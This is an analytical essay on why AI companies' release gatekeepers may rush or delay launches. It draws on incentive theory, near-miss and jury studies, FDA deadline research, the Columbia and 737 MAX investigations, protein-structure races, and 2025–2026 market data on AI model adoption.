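An employee's attention also depends on what the employer pays for. Economists who studied incentives used to worry mainly that employees would work too little. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' scores in basic skills, teachers may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests leave out. The bonus may therefore make the education worse even if it makes the teachers work more.

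One of the paper's examples resembles an AI launch. A homeowner who hires a builder can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure attention to detail. Homeowners rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can badly disrupt their lives. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this by showing that, under their assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonuses.

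The same argument applies to a team that must both ship a model and look for ways it might fail. Suppose the team is willing to work 40 hours a week on a fixed salary, and the release's value to the company is the hours spent on shipping multiplied by the hours spent looking for failures. If the team splits its time evenly, as the company asks, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. The company then adds a bonus for launching early. An hour spent looking for failures is just as tiring as an hour spent on shipping but now earns less, so the team spends all its time on shipping. Even if the bonus leads the team to work 45 hours, the value falls to 45 × 0 = 0.

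In this version, even a tiny bonus moves all staff time away from safety work, because the hours are perfectly interchangeable and the team has no preference about how to use them. In practice the effect should be more gradual, since many people who test models for dangers care about the result and a company can check some of what they do. The effect can even reverse. In the more general version of the model, a bonus for the measured task becomes more attractive when doing that task makes the other one easier. If finishing a product also reveals its faults, as may well happen with ordinary errors, a reward for finishing helps with both. This is much less plausible for hidden hacking abilities, because searching for them takes separate time.

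This bonus also hurts the company, so a company that understood the problem would offer it only if it could measure safety well or had little to lose from a failure. A strong reward for launch dates may therefore be a result of the externality as well as a separate cause of early releases. In the earlier notation, a company with a small *s* has less reason to keep *B* small.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. An AI company could pay its product team for speed and keep the safety team's pay independent of the release date. This does not solve the problem at the release gate, because the gatekeeper makes one decision about both the date and the harm. Their model is a reason to keep the gatekeeper's pay independent of the launch.

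Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary businesses. Franchisees of fast-food chains keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory because a franchisee has a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, but a hired manager does not and might neglect it to earn a sales bonus. Electronics firms also tended to use their own sales staff where they found individual sales hard to measure. Neither finding concerns safety or measures how much testing a launch bonus would displace.

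### What people learn from a lucky escape

A launch team soon finds out whether it met its date. Feedback about harm is rare, and people can easily misread it when it comes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, in which chance helped prevent a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the one who succeeded, and both scored much higher than the one who failed.

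In a second set of studies, the participants made a risky choice themselves. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same materials, but added a paragraph about earlier near misses for one group. People in this group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

That last result complicates one of the tests for bias, which checks whether gatekeepers' private forecasts of harm turn out too low. After a near miss, someone may still write down the right probability but take it less seriously when deciding, so an accurate forecast would not show that a gatekeeper is unbiased.

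A good record justifies some reassurance. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks it equally likely that each release has a one-in-200 or a one-in-20 chance of disaster, for an average of 2.75%. Twenty releases without a disaster would happen about 90% of the time at the lower risk and 36% of the time at the higher one. After such a run, the average should fall to about 1.8%. Most of the risk remains, and the calculation assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the last twenty, although a new frontier model usually has abilities that its predecessors lacked.

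A near miss should be less reassuring than an uneventful release, because it is evidence that something can go wrong. But most people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who regard a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risk. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, distinguishes a "resilient" interpretation, that good work prevented the accident, from a "vulnerable" one, that luck did. In his warning about the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei is trying to persuade people of the vulnerable interpretation.

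The effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. In July 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead. *Close encounters* describes how two geographers studied whether the near miss made people less willing to evacuate when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and found no sign that it had. Researchers also know little about how near misses affect groups, although committees often have a say at release gates. One member might insist on treating a near miss as a sign of vulnerability, or the members might reassure each other.

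### Juries and the written estimate

If people give scattered harms too little weight, and a good record makes them feel safer than they should, it would help to write down an estimate of the total harm before each release, though a company may have a legal reason not to.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, presented almost 500 jury-eligible people with cases about car accidents. The cases varied in whether and how the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. Economists generally recommend this comparison, and government agencies make it when they write safety rules. Yet the mock jurors more often awarded punitive damages, which punish rather than compensate, against companies that had done the analysis. Companies that put a higher value on human life, which would have justified more spending on safety, got larger penalties. Jurors apparently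 used the company's own figure as a starting point for the award.

Viscusi connects this with real verdicts. In one case, a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. The company had estimated that a better latch would cost $100,000 in tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later overturned. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the death of an identifiable person and ignore the low probability of the accident. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the experimental result unsurprising after the outrage over the Ford Pinto, for which Ford had rejected an $11 safety change on cost-benefit grounds.

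The effect of this jury behavior on an AI company depends on whether the company has already written the estimate. Suppose a harm has a one-in-200 chance, and a written cost-benefit analysis would add $1 billion to the damages if the harm occurred. Writing the analysis then has an expected legal cost of $5 million. A company might reasonably skip the analysis unless it is likely to improve the decision by more than that. The gatekeeper would then compare a precise figure for lost revenue with a few paragraphs describing the harm, which makes the harm even less visible. Once the estimate exists, however, the threat of a large award makes releasing the model more expensive and can discourage the release.

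The results come from a survey, so respondents did not deliberate together as a jury would. A follow-up, *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002), again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the company presented its analysis at trial. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert argues that a related article by Reid Hastie and Viscusi fails to make its case for legal change. A more basic limit for AI is that juries only hear cases that someone brings, and a harm may be so scattered that nobody sues.

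### When blame and uncertainty favor waiting

Several experiments suggest that people can become too cautious when they expect others, such as juries, to judge their decisions afterward. In *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994), Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm others through side effects. People were more reluctant to allow the drug if it was not yet on the market, especially if they expected to have to justify their decision. Those who expected to justify it were also more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else.

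Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from inaction, works in a similar way. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. Many refused the vaccine even when it was clearly less dangerous than the flu. In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found little evidence of a general omission bias in vaccination decisions, so its strength is in dispute.

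People may also avoid an option because they do not know the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. When Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann varied the bets in *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), people facing possible losses or low probabilities were mostly indifferent between known and unknown odds, or even preferred unknown ones. Aversion to unknown odds could favor delaying a release, because nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a disaster. But a severe harm from a release is both a loss and improbable, so this aversion is the weakest argument for expecting excessive caution.

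Each of these tendencies can favor either side, depending on what the gatekeeper regards as normal and who will ask for an explanation.

| | Favors delay when | Favors release when |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | The model offers something new, and the gatekeeper must answer to the public or to possible victims | Similar models are already available, or the gatekeeper answers mainly to people who lose from a delay |
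| **Omission bias** | A model stays private until someone approves it | A launch has a date and goes ahead unless someone stops it |
| **Aversion to unknown odds** | The cost of waiting is familiar and the risk of release is not | A rival's plans are unknown, and earlier launches have made releasing feel routine |

A company can therefore change the pressure on a gatekeeper without changing any of the costs. If it announces a launch date while testing is still under way, the person who asks for more time has to act and explain why. A rule that keeps the model private until the gatekeeper approves its release puts that burden on the people who want to launch.

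Tetlock and Boettger's finding about passing the decision on may be as relevant as their finding about caution. After a bad release at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could say that it only advises, and the chief executive could cite the group's advice. Two people who each expect the other to be blamed may both be less careful than one person who expects all the blame.

### From students to executives

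Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and most had little at stake. In the concentration experiment, the researchers chose three people from each session of about 30 to carry out their work plans and paid them €100 on top of the voucher. A release decision can involve hundreds of millions of dollars, and the gatekeeper has staff who can add up scattered costs. That should reduce the bias if the staff add up both sides, but a finance department routinely forecasts revenue, while harm to outsiders is estimated only if someone asks.

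Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues found no correlation between their subjects' cognitive skills and the bias, although subjects who took longer over the combined choice showed less of it. This does not establish that thinking longer reduces the bias, since people who are less prone to it may simply be slower. If thinking longer does reduce it, and this holds for executives, a gatekeeper who decides in the last hour before a launch is more likely to show the bias than one who has a week.

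Experts judged risk better than laypeople in some studies but not in others. NASA staff rated near misses much as students did. Newswise reports similar results from studies of floods and hurricanes, in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, however, Viscusi found that judges made fewer errors about risk and damages than laypeople did. Jurors' errors were greatest in cases with a low probability of a large loss, which is the kind of harm that safety frameworks cover. For the mock-jury result, a sample of ordinary people is an advantage, because the jurors whom a company fears are ordinary people too.

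None of these experiments has a person or an AI agent decide on a release while a competitor prepares its own, so they cannot measure how bias and rivalry combine. Pressure from a rival might make a bias worse by leaving less time to think, or make it irrelevant if the rival's launch would determine the decision with or without the bias. A direct test would give participants a product with a known delay cost and a known chance of harm. The researcher could then vary, one at a time, whether the harm falls on one person or many, whether it reduces the participants' own earnings, and whether they get a bonus for releasing on time. Including a second participant who might release first would add competition.

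## Records from drug approval, spaceflight, aircraft and science

Nobody has run that test on a company, but drug regulators, NASA, Boeing and biology laboratories have left records of how they acted when they had something to lose by delaying. The oldest argument based on such records is that gatekeepers are too cautious.

### When the victims of approval have names

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she thought the safety data were inadequate. In countries that had allowed it, women who took the drug during pregnancy gave birth to more than 10,000 children with severe defects. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

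Journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug that the FDA approved, but when the agency delays a good drug, patients die of a disease they already had, and their families seldom learn that a drug might have saved them. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count.

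The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the new rules in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced fewer than half as many new drugs as he estimated, from earlier trends, they would have without the 1962 law. Keeping useless drugs off the market could have made up for this, but Peltzman found little sign that doctors before the law had been trying new drugs and then giving them up as useless. He concluded that patients had lost on balance, by about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drugs would have cost them.

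Both parts of this calculation are open to doubt. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, where the American law did not apply, although the decline was smaller. And doctors often cannot tell from experience whether a drug works, which is why researchers run controlled trials.

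More recent evidence suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the disease. A standard drug trial accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what chance would be best for patients, given how deadly each disease is and how much harm a useless treatment does. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best figure was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer it was below 2%, so the 2.5% standard was slightly too lax. The FDA is no longer slow by international standards. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's first review took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 at the European agency.

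In the notation used earlier, an official who fears blame for a bad approval has a negative *B*, a personal reward for waiting. Congress and the press hold the FDA responsible for deaths caused by a bad drug, but not for deaths caused by a delay. The externality does not explain the agency's caution, because patients bear the harm in both cases.

If gatekeepers avoid whichever harm others can see and blame them for, the FDA should move faster when the people waiting for a drug become visible. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) that reviews were shorter for drugs against diseases with more press coverage and richer patient organizations. In the best-known example, AIDS activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency soon announced quicker procedures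 for life-threatening diseases. Both observations fit this explanation, but neither is an experiment, and a disease that gets a lot of attention may also be one for which a new drug is more valuable. This complicates proposals for governments to approve AI models before release, because the approving agency could be too strict or too lenient, depending on who complains to it.

### When delay got a deadline

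In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency agreed to reach most of its decisions by a fixed date. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law forces the agency to meet the deadline, but the fees pay for many of its reviewers and Congress has to renew them every five years, so late decisions could visibly put the FDA's own funding at risk.

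Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched in the last weeks before the review deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning (the most serious kind a drug label can carry). They also had 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one form of the drug.

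These estimates are imprecise because few drugs have such serious problems. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for the late approvals, with an interval from under 3% to about 36%.

In a letter to the journal, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA wrote that the dataset contained errors and that their own analysis found no significant association. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three new co-authors, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before the deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's expert committees suggested that the deadline cut short the last stage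 of discussion.

A separate team found a smaller effect in later data. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, with an interval from about 1.2 to 3.1. However, drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. This suggests a quick review often indicates an easy case. If reviewers finish the easy cases early, more of the drugs approved near the deadline will be difficult cases, and those would have more safety problems even if nobody hurried.

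Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li partly avoid this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). They found that drug regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that these drugs later cause more hospitalizations and deaths. Difficult applications have no obvious reason to be ready just before Christmas, so hurried reviewing is the more likely explanation. The regulators faced no competitors and had no sales to lose. They apparently wanted to finish pending work, which suggests that even an arbitrary date can make reviewers less careful.

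Even so, the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew at no more than about 56,000 years. That comparison leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the gap is wide. A deadline can therefore cause more bad approvals and still do more good than harm if the agency was too slow before. It would not have this benefit at a company that already had good commercial reasons to hurry.

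### A countdown at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart during its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to accept foam loss that its own design rules prohibited, and how a deadline a year away may have contributed.

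NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. Meeting the date required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Managers briefed the head of NASA every month, typically with more than half of their slides on how many days of margin remained before the launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

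Nothing drew as much attention to the foam. Foam or other debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and NASA had gradually come to treat this as a maintenance problem, much as one would expect from the near-miss experiments. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, and the heat of re-entry might have burned through the hull if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to be underneath. NASA had a procedure for analyzing hazards when it designed or changed a part, but none for updating the analysis when something went wrong in flight.

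In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the tank and hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have forced the agency to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had given that classification to every earlier foam loss it had noticed from the same part of the tank. This time, managers only asked for a study, due after the next launch. They later postponed the study until after Columbia's flight as well.

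The next launch had to pass a flight readiness review, the shuttle program's release gate. NASA's safety office told the reviewers there was a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same place. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later put the rate of foam loss there at about 10% of flights, ten times what the safety office had implied. The office had left out several earlier losses and counted flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. The managers accepted that it was safe to fly. The chair of the mission management team attended the review and raised no objection, but three months later, during Columbia's last flight, she called the reasoning "lousy" in an email.

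Delaying that launch beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past an agreed 180-day limit, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. When the board asked whether the pressure had been excessive, senior managers said no but many employees said yes, and the board thought the evidence favored the employees. It wrote that the date influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch, but concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers reacted to the foam. The board did not claim that NASA would have grounded the shuttle if the date had been later. It also blamed the accident on a long history of tight budgets, changing priorities and a poor safety culture.

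Some details suggest that the Node 2 launch date distorted judgment. By December 2002, managers expected to launch one or two months late, yet they kept the official target and continued to take extra risks to meet it, cutting tests and scheduling work over holidays. The date had begun as a reasonable result of a planning exercise in 2001, and managers had assumed they could move it if necessary, but that became harder after NASA staked its credibility on it.

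NASA had no competitor that would launch Node 2 first, so the race models do not apply. The externality is also a weak explanation, because the agency lost its own astronauts, a spacecraft and much of its reputation. Misjudgment is a better explanation, since the safety office's estimate was wrong by a factor of ten and the managers accepted it. Personal incentives may also have played a part. Workers told the board that colleagues were praised for finding an extra day in the schedule, and that nobody wanted to be the one to say that NASA could not meet the date.

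### What a simulator would have cost Boeing

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a new and more efficient aircraft from Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

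According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), pressure over costs and the schedule undermined the aircraft's safety. Managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. The head of the program called it an "excitement generator" and said one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one type of electronics testing to save money and considered further cuts to flight tests and simulator work.

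Boeing could calculate one possible cost unusually precisely because of a contract with Southwest Airlines. Boeing promised in 2011 to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft with an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

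This gave Boeing a reason to avoid drawing the FAA's attention to anything new. In 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more scrutiny and training. Managers also rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might lead to simulator training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test result, although it appeared in at least six internal documents.

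The simulator clause was a bad bargain for Boeing. By January 2020, the company put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion. Counting only the Southwest payment, accepting the training would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a loss by more than 1 or 2 percentage points ($200 million or $400 million divided by $19 billion). Boeing may still have acted in its own interest, since other airlines might also have wanted a discount or bought from Airbus, and simulator training might not have prevented the crashes. But the company stood to lose so much that the externality cannot be the whole explanation. Either Boeing thought the chance of a disaster was tiny, or the people who made the decisions had other things to gain.

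There is some evidence for both. Michael Teal, the program's chief engineer, approved a change in 2016 that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. He told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken so long to respond. If so, Boeing had the information it needed, but Teal did not. Boeing also gave him restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016, which the committee says was to thank him for keeping to the schedule. This is the closest these records come to showing a personal reward for shipping on time, but the committee does not show that he expected the options or that they affected his decision about MCAS.

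The FAA lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They have a regulator's duties but are paid by the company, which puts them in much the same position as an AI company's safety staff.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is harsher than the Columbia board's. It attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions, poor transparency and grossly insufficient oversight. A draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo had no comparable crashes. Competition alone therefore did not make the MAX unsafe, although it helps explain why Boeing wanted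 to avoid the training.

### Rushed protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies competition in structural biology, a field with far more cases. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins, often by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and building a model that fits the results. They deposit the finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Researchers can use the archive to see how long a team worked on a structure after collecting the data. It also includes standard measures of each structure's accuracy, which are a more direct measure of quality than researchers usually have.

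A scientist who keeps working on a protein structure can improve it but may lose credit to another team that publishes first. Suppose, with invented figures, that another month of work would make a paper 3% more valuable, and that coming second would reduce its value by 20%. The extra month is worthwhile if the chance that a rival publishes during it is below 15%. Important proteins attract more teams, which raises this chance, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

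The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein used what scientists could know about a protein beforehand to estimate how much attention its structure would get. Proteins with higher estimates attracted more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster and at lower quality.

Important proteins could also have poorer structures because they are harder to work on, even without competition. But a harder protein should take longer, and these structures took less time. Hill and Stein also looked at scientists whose jobs depend less on being first to publish. Many of them work for large projects that aim to determine as many structures as possible and make them public. The link between a protein's potential and a rushed, poorer structure was weaker in this group, whereas difficulty alone should have lowered quality by the same amount.

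This is close to the test for personal incentives described earlier, although the two groups may choose different proteins or use different methods. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy concludes that a race need not produce worse work if researchers have different incentives.

The poor structures also create an externality, because other scientists have to work with them or redo them. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion for the period since 1971. That cost is spread over many laboratories and decades, whereas a team that loses a race finds out when the other paper appears.

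*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) compared the winners and losers of races to publish the same structure. The losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they got less attention. The structural biologists surveyed expected a larger penalty than Hill and Stein found. A gatekeeper who makes the same mistake overestimates *C*, the private cost of delay, and may release too early even with a perfect estimate of the harm.

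### Looking only at disasters

Investigators studied Columbia and the 737 MAX because of their accidents. Suppose half of all large engineering projects have a countdown clock and the clocks have no effect on safety. Investigators will still find a clock in about half of the projects that end in disaster, and each one will look like a warning managers ignored. To learn whether the clocks affect safety, someone would also have to count them in projects that went well.

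The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had the same problem with its own data. Five of the seven known cases of foam loss from one part of the tank had occurred on Columbia's flights, and the board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious pattern. But Columbia had carried a suitable camera for longer than most of the other shuttles, and NASA had usable pictures from 26 of its 28 flights, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30. The board concluded that Columbia probably had more known cases because NASA had more pictures of its tanks.

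| Record | Comparison | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Review deadlines** | Drugs approved at other times | Reviewers may finish difficult cases last |
| **Holidays and month-ends** | Drugs approved at other times of the year | Companies may hurry their applications too |
| **Columbia** | None without the same schedule pressure | Investigators chose the case because of the accident |
| **737 MAX** | None with similar pressure and no crash | Investigators chose the case because of the crashes |
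| **Protein structures** | Scientists with less to gain from being first | The two groups may choose different proteins |

The studies with comparison groups are therefore better evidence that time pressure lowers quality, but weaker evidence of how it does so. A table of drug approvals cannot show what a reviewer left out in the last week, whereas the accident investigators could read emails and question managers. The investigators found that Boeing's staff had a financial reason to conceal a new function, and that NASA's managers moved the due date of a study instead of the date of a launch. Neither would show up in a forecast of harm, because in both cases the pressure affected what the gatekeeper knew before making the forecast.

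The harms also differ from those of an AI release. A poor protein structure wastes other scientists' time, and a crash has a definite date and place. Drug side effects are the most similar, because they can be spread over thousands of patients who would have been ill anyway. The FDA can find them only because doctors and companies report problems for years after approval. A similar study of AI companies would need every model's launch date and the amount of testing that remained when the company set that date, including for models that caused no trouble.

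## Market data on what a delay costs

AI executives may overestimate what a late launch costs, much as structural biologists overestimated the penalty for coming second. Data on how customers choose between models gives some idea of the real cost, although much of this data comes from companies with a stake in the market.

### How quickly customers move to a new model

Businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. They pay by the token, a word or part of a word. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single API, so they can switch models easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's usage figures and data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and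 one has a post at Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

The most popular model on OpenRouter typically held the top spot for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed in February. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by midyear. xAI then took the lead after releasing a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August.

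A company can lose share without losing customers, so these swings can make a delay look more damaging than it is. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share within a week, yet usage of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, so most of Grok's usage was new to the market. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, and usage of rival models changed little.

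If a new model mainly replaces the company's own older one, customers will keep paying for the older one during a delay. Demirer and colleagues found that big developers often price new models about the same as their predecessors, so the company loses little revenue from these customers at first. It does lose revenue from the extra work they would have given a better model, and from any customers who get tired of waiting and leave. How many would leave is hard to estimate from these data, because the comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of each launch and customers may leave more slowly.

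When a customer does move, it may take nearly all its business with it. More than half of the firms on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in data up to April 2026.

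### Whether the first users stay

A first-mover advantage requires early customers to stay after rivals catch up. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, looked for such customers in OpenRouter's records. The study comes from the venture capital firm a16z and OpenRouter, which earns a fee on the requests it handles.

Most groups of new users soon left the model they had tried, but a few early groups stayed much longer. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. Among GPT-4o mini users, only those who started in its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had a problem no earlier model could solve, and that they built their systems around the first model that solved it and then had little reason to switch. If so,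 a company has only a short time to win such customers, and could miss its chance by delaying a release.

Greater need among people who adopt a model in its first month could explain the retention figures equally well. These users might have been just as loyal if the model had come out a month later. In that case, a delay would postpone their arrival without losing them, unless a rival solved the same problem first. The theory is also hard to refute, because Aubakirova and colleagues infer a good fit from users staying. When no group stays, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, they conclude that the model never had a good fit.

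The study also counts users who leave a model, even if they stay with the company, which is what a gatekeeper cares about. Someone who switches from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude model counts as a loss in these figures, although Anthropic has kept the customer. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, which suggests that the loss of a customer may be temporary.

In Qi's timing game, the first company to release permanently keeps a larger share of the market, α. The OpenRouter data support a weaker advantage that lasts for months and applies to only some customers. Rushing should therefore be worth less than in Qi's worked examples, though the data are not good enough to estimate α.

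### Pioneers and survivors

Older research shows how easily people can overestimate the advantage of being first to market. In the 1980s, studies of American businesses typically found that market pioneers held about 30% of their markets, well ahead of later entrants. Many of these studies used a database of businesses that were still operating, which left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. They also relied on managers to say whether their own company had been a pioneer, and managers at a successful latecomer might remember it as one of the first.

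Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis avoided both problems in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993) by using historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' market share averaged 10%. If the failures count as zero, the surviving pioneers averaged about 19%, so leaving out the failures would nearly double the apparent reward for being first. Only 11% of pioneers still led their markets. The companies that became early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

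Those markets took decades to develop, so a 13-year gap is weak evidence of what an AI company would lose by waiting a month. But the same bias can still affect an executive's judgment, because people remember ChatGPT as proof that an early launch can win a market and mostly forget the earlier chatbots that failed.

### Business and consumer shares in 2026

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes the most regular figures on business customers. It counts a business as an AI company's customer if the business made any payment to that company that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses. The figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, VentureBeat (2026) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, a November update by Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026).

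| Share of businesses paying | October 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 35.8% | 32.3% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| **Anthropic** | 14.3% | 34.4% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| **Any AI company** | 44.8% | 50.6% | about 56% | 56.8% |

Anthropic tripled its share in a year, and OpenAI's share also grew over that year. Their shares for October 2026 add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies. That is about 70% of OpenAI's business customers. These customers can move work from one company to the other without signing a new contract. This makes it easier for either company to lose their work and to win it back, and Ramp's count of customers would not show either move.

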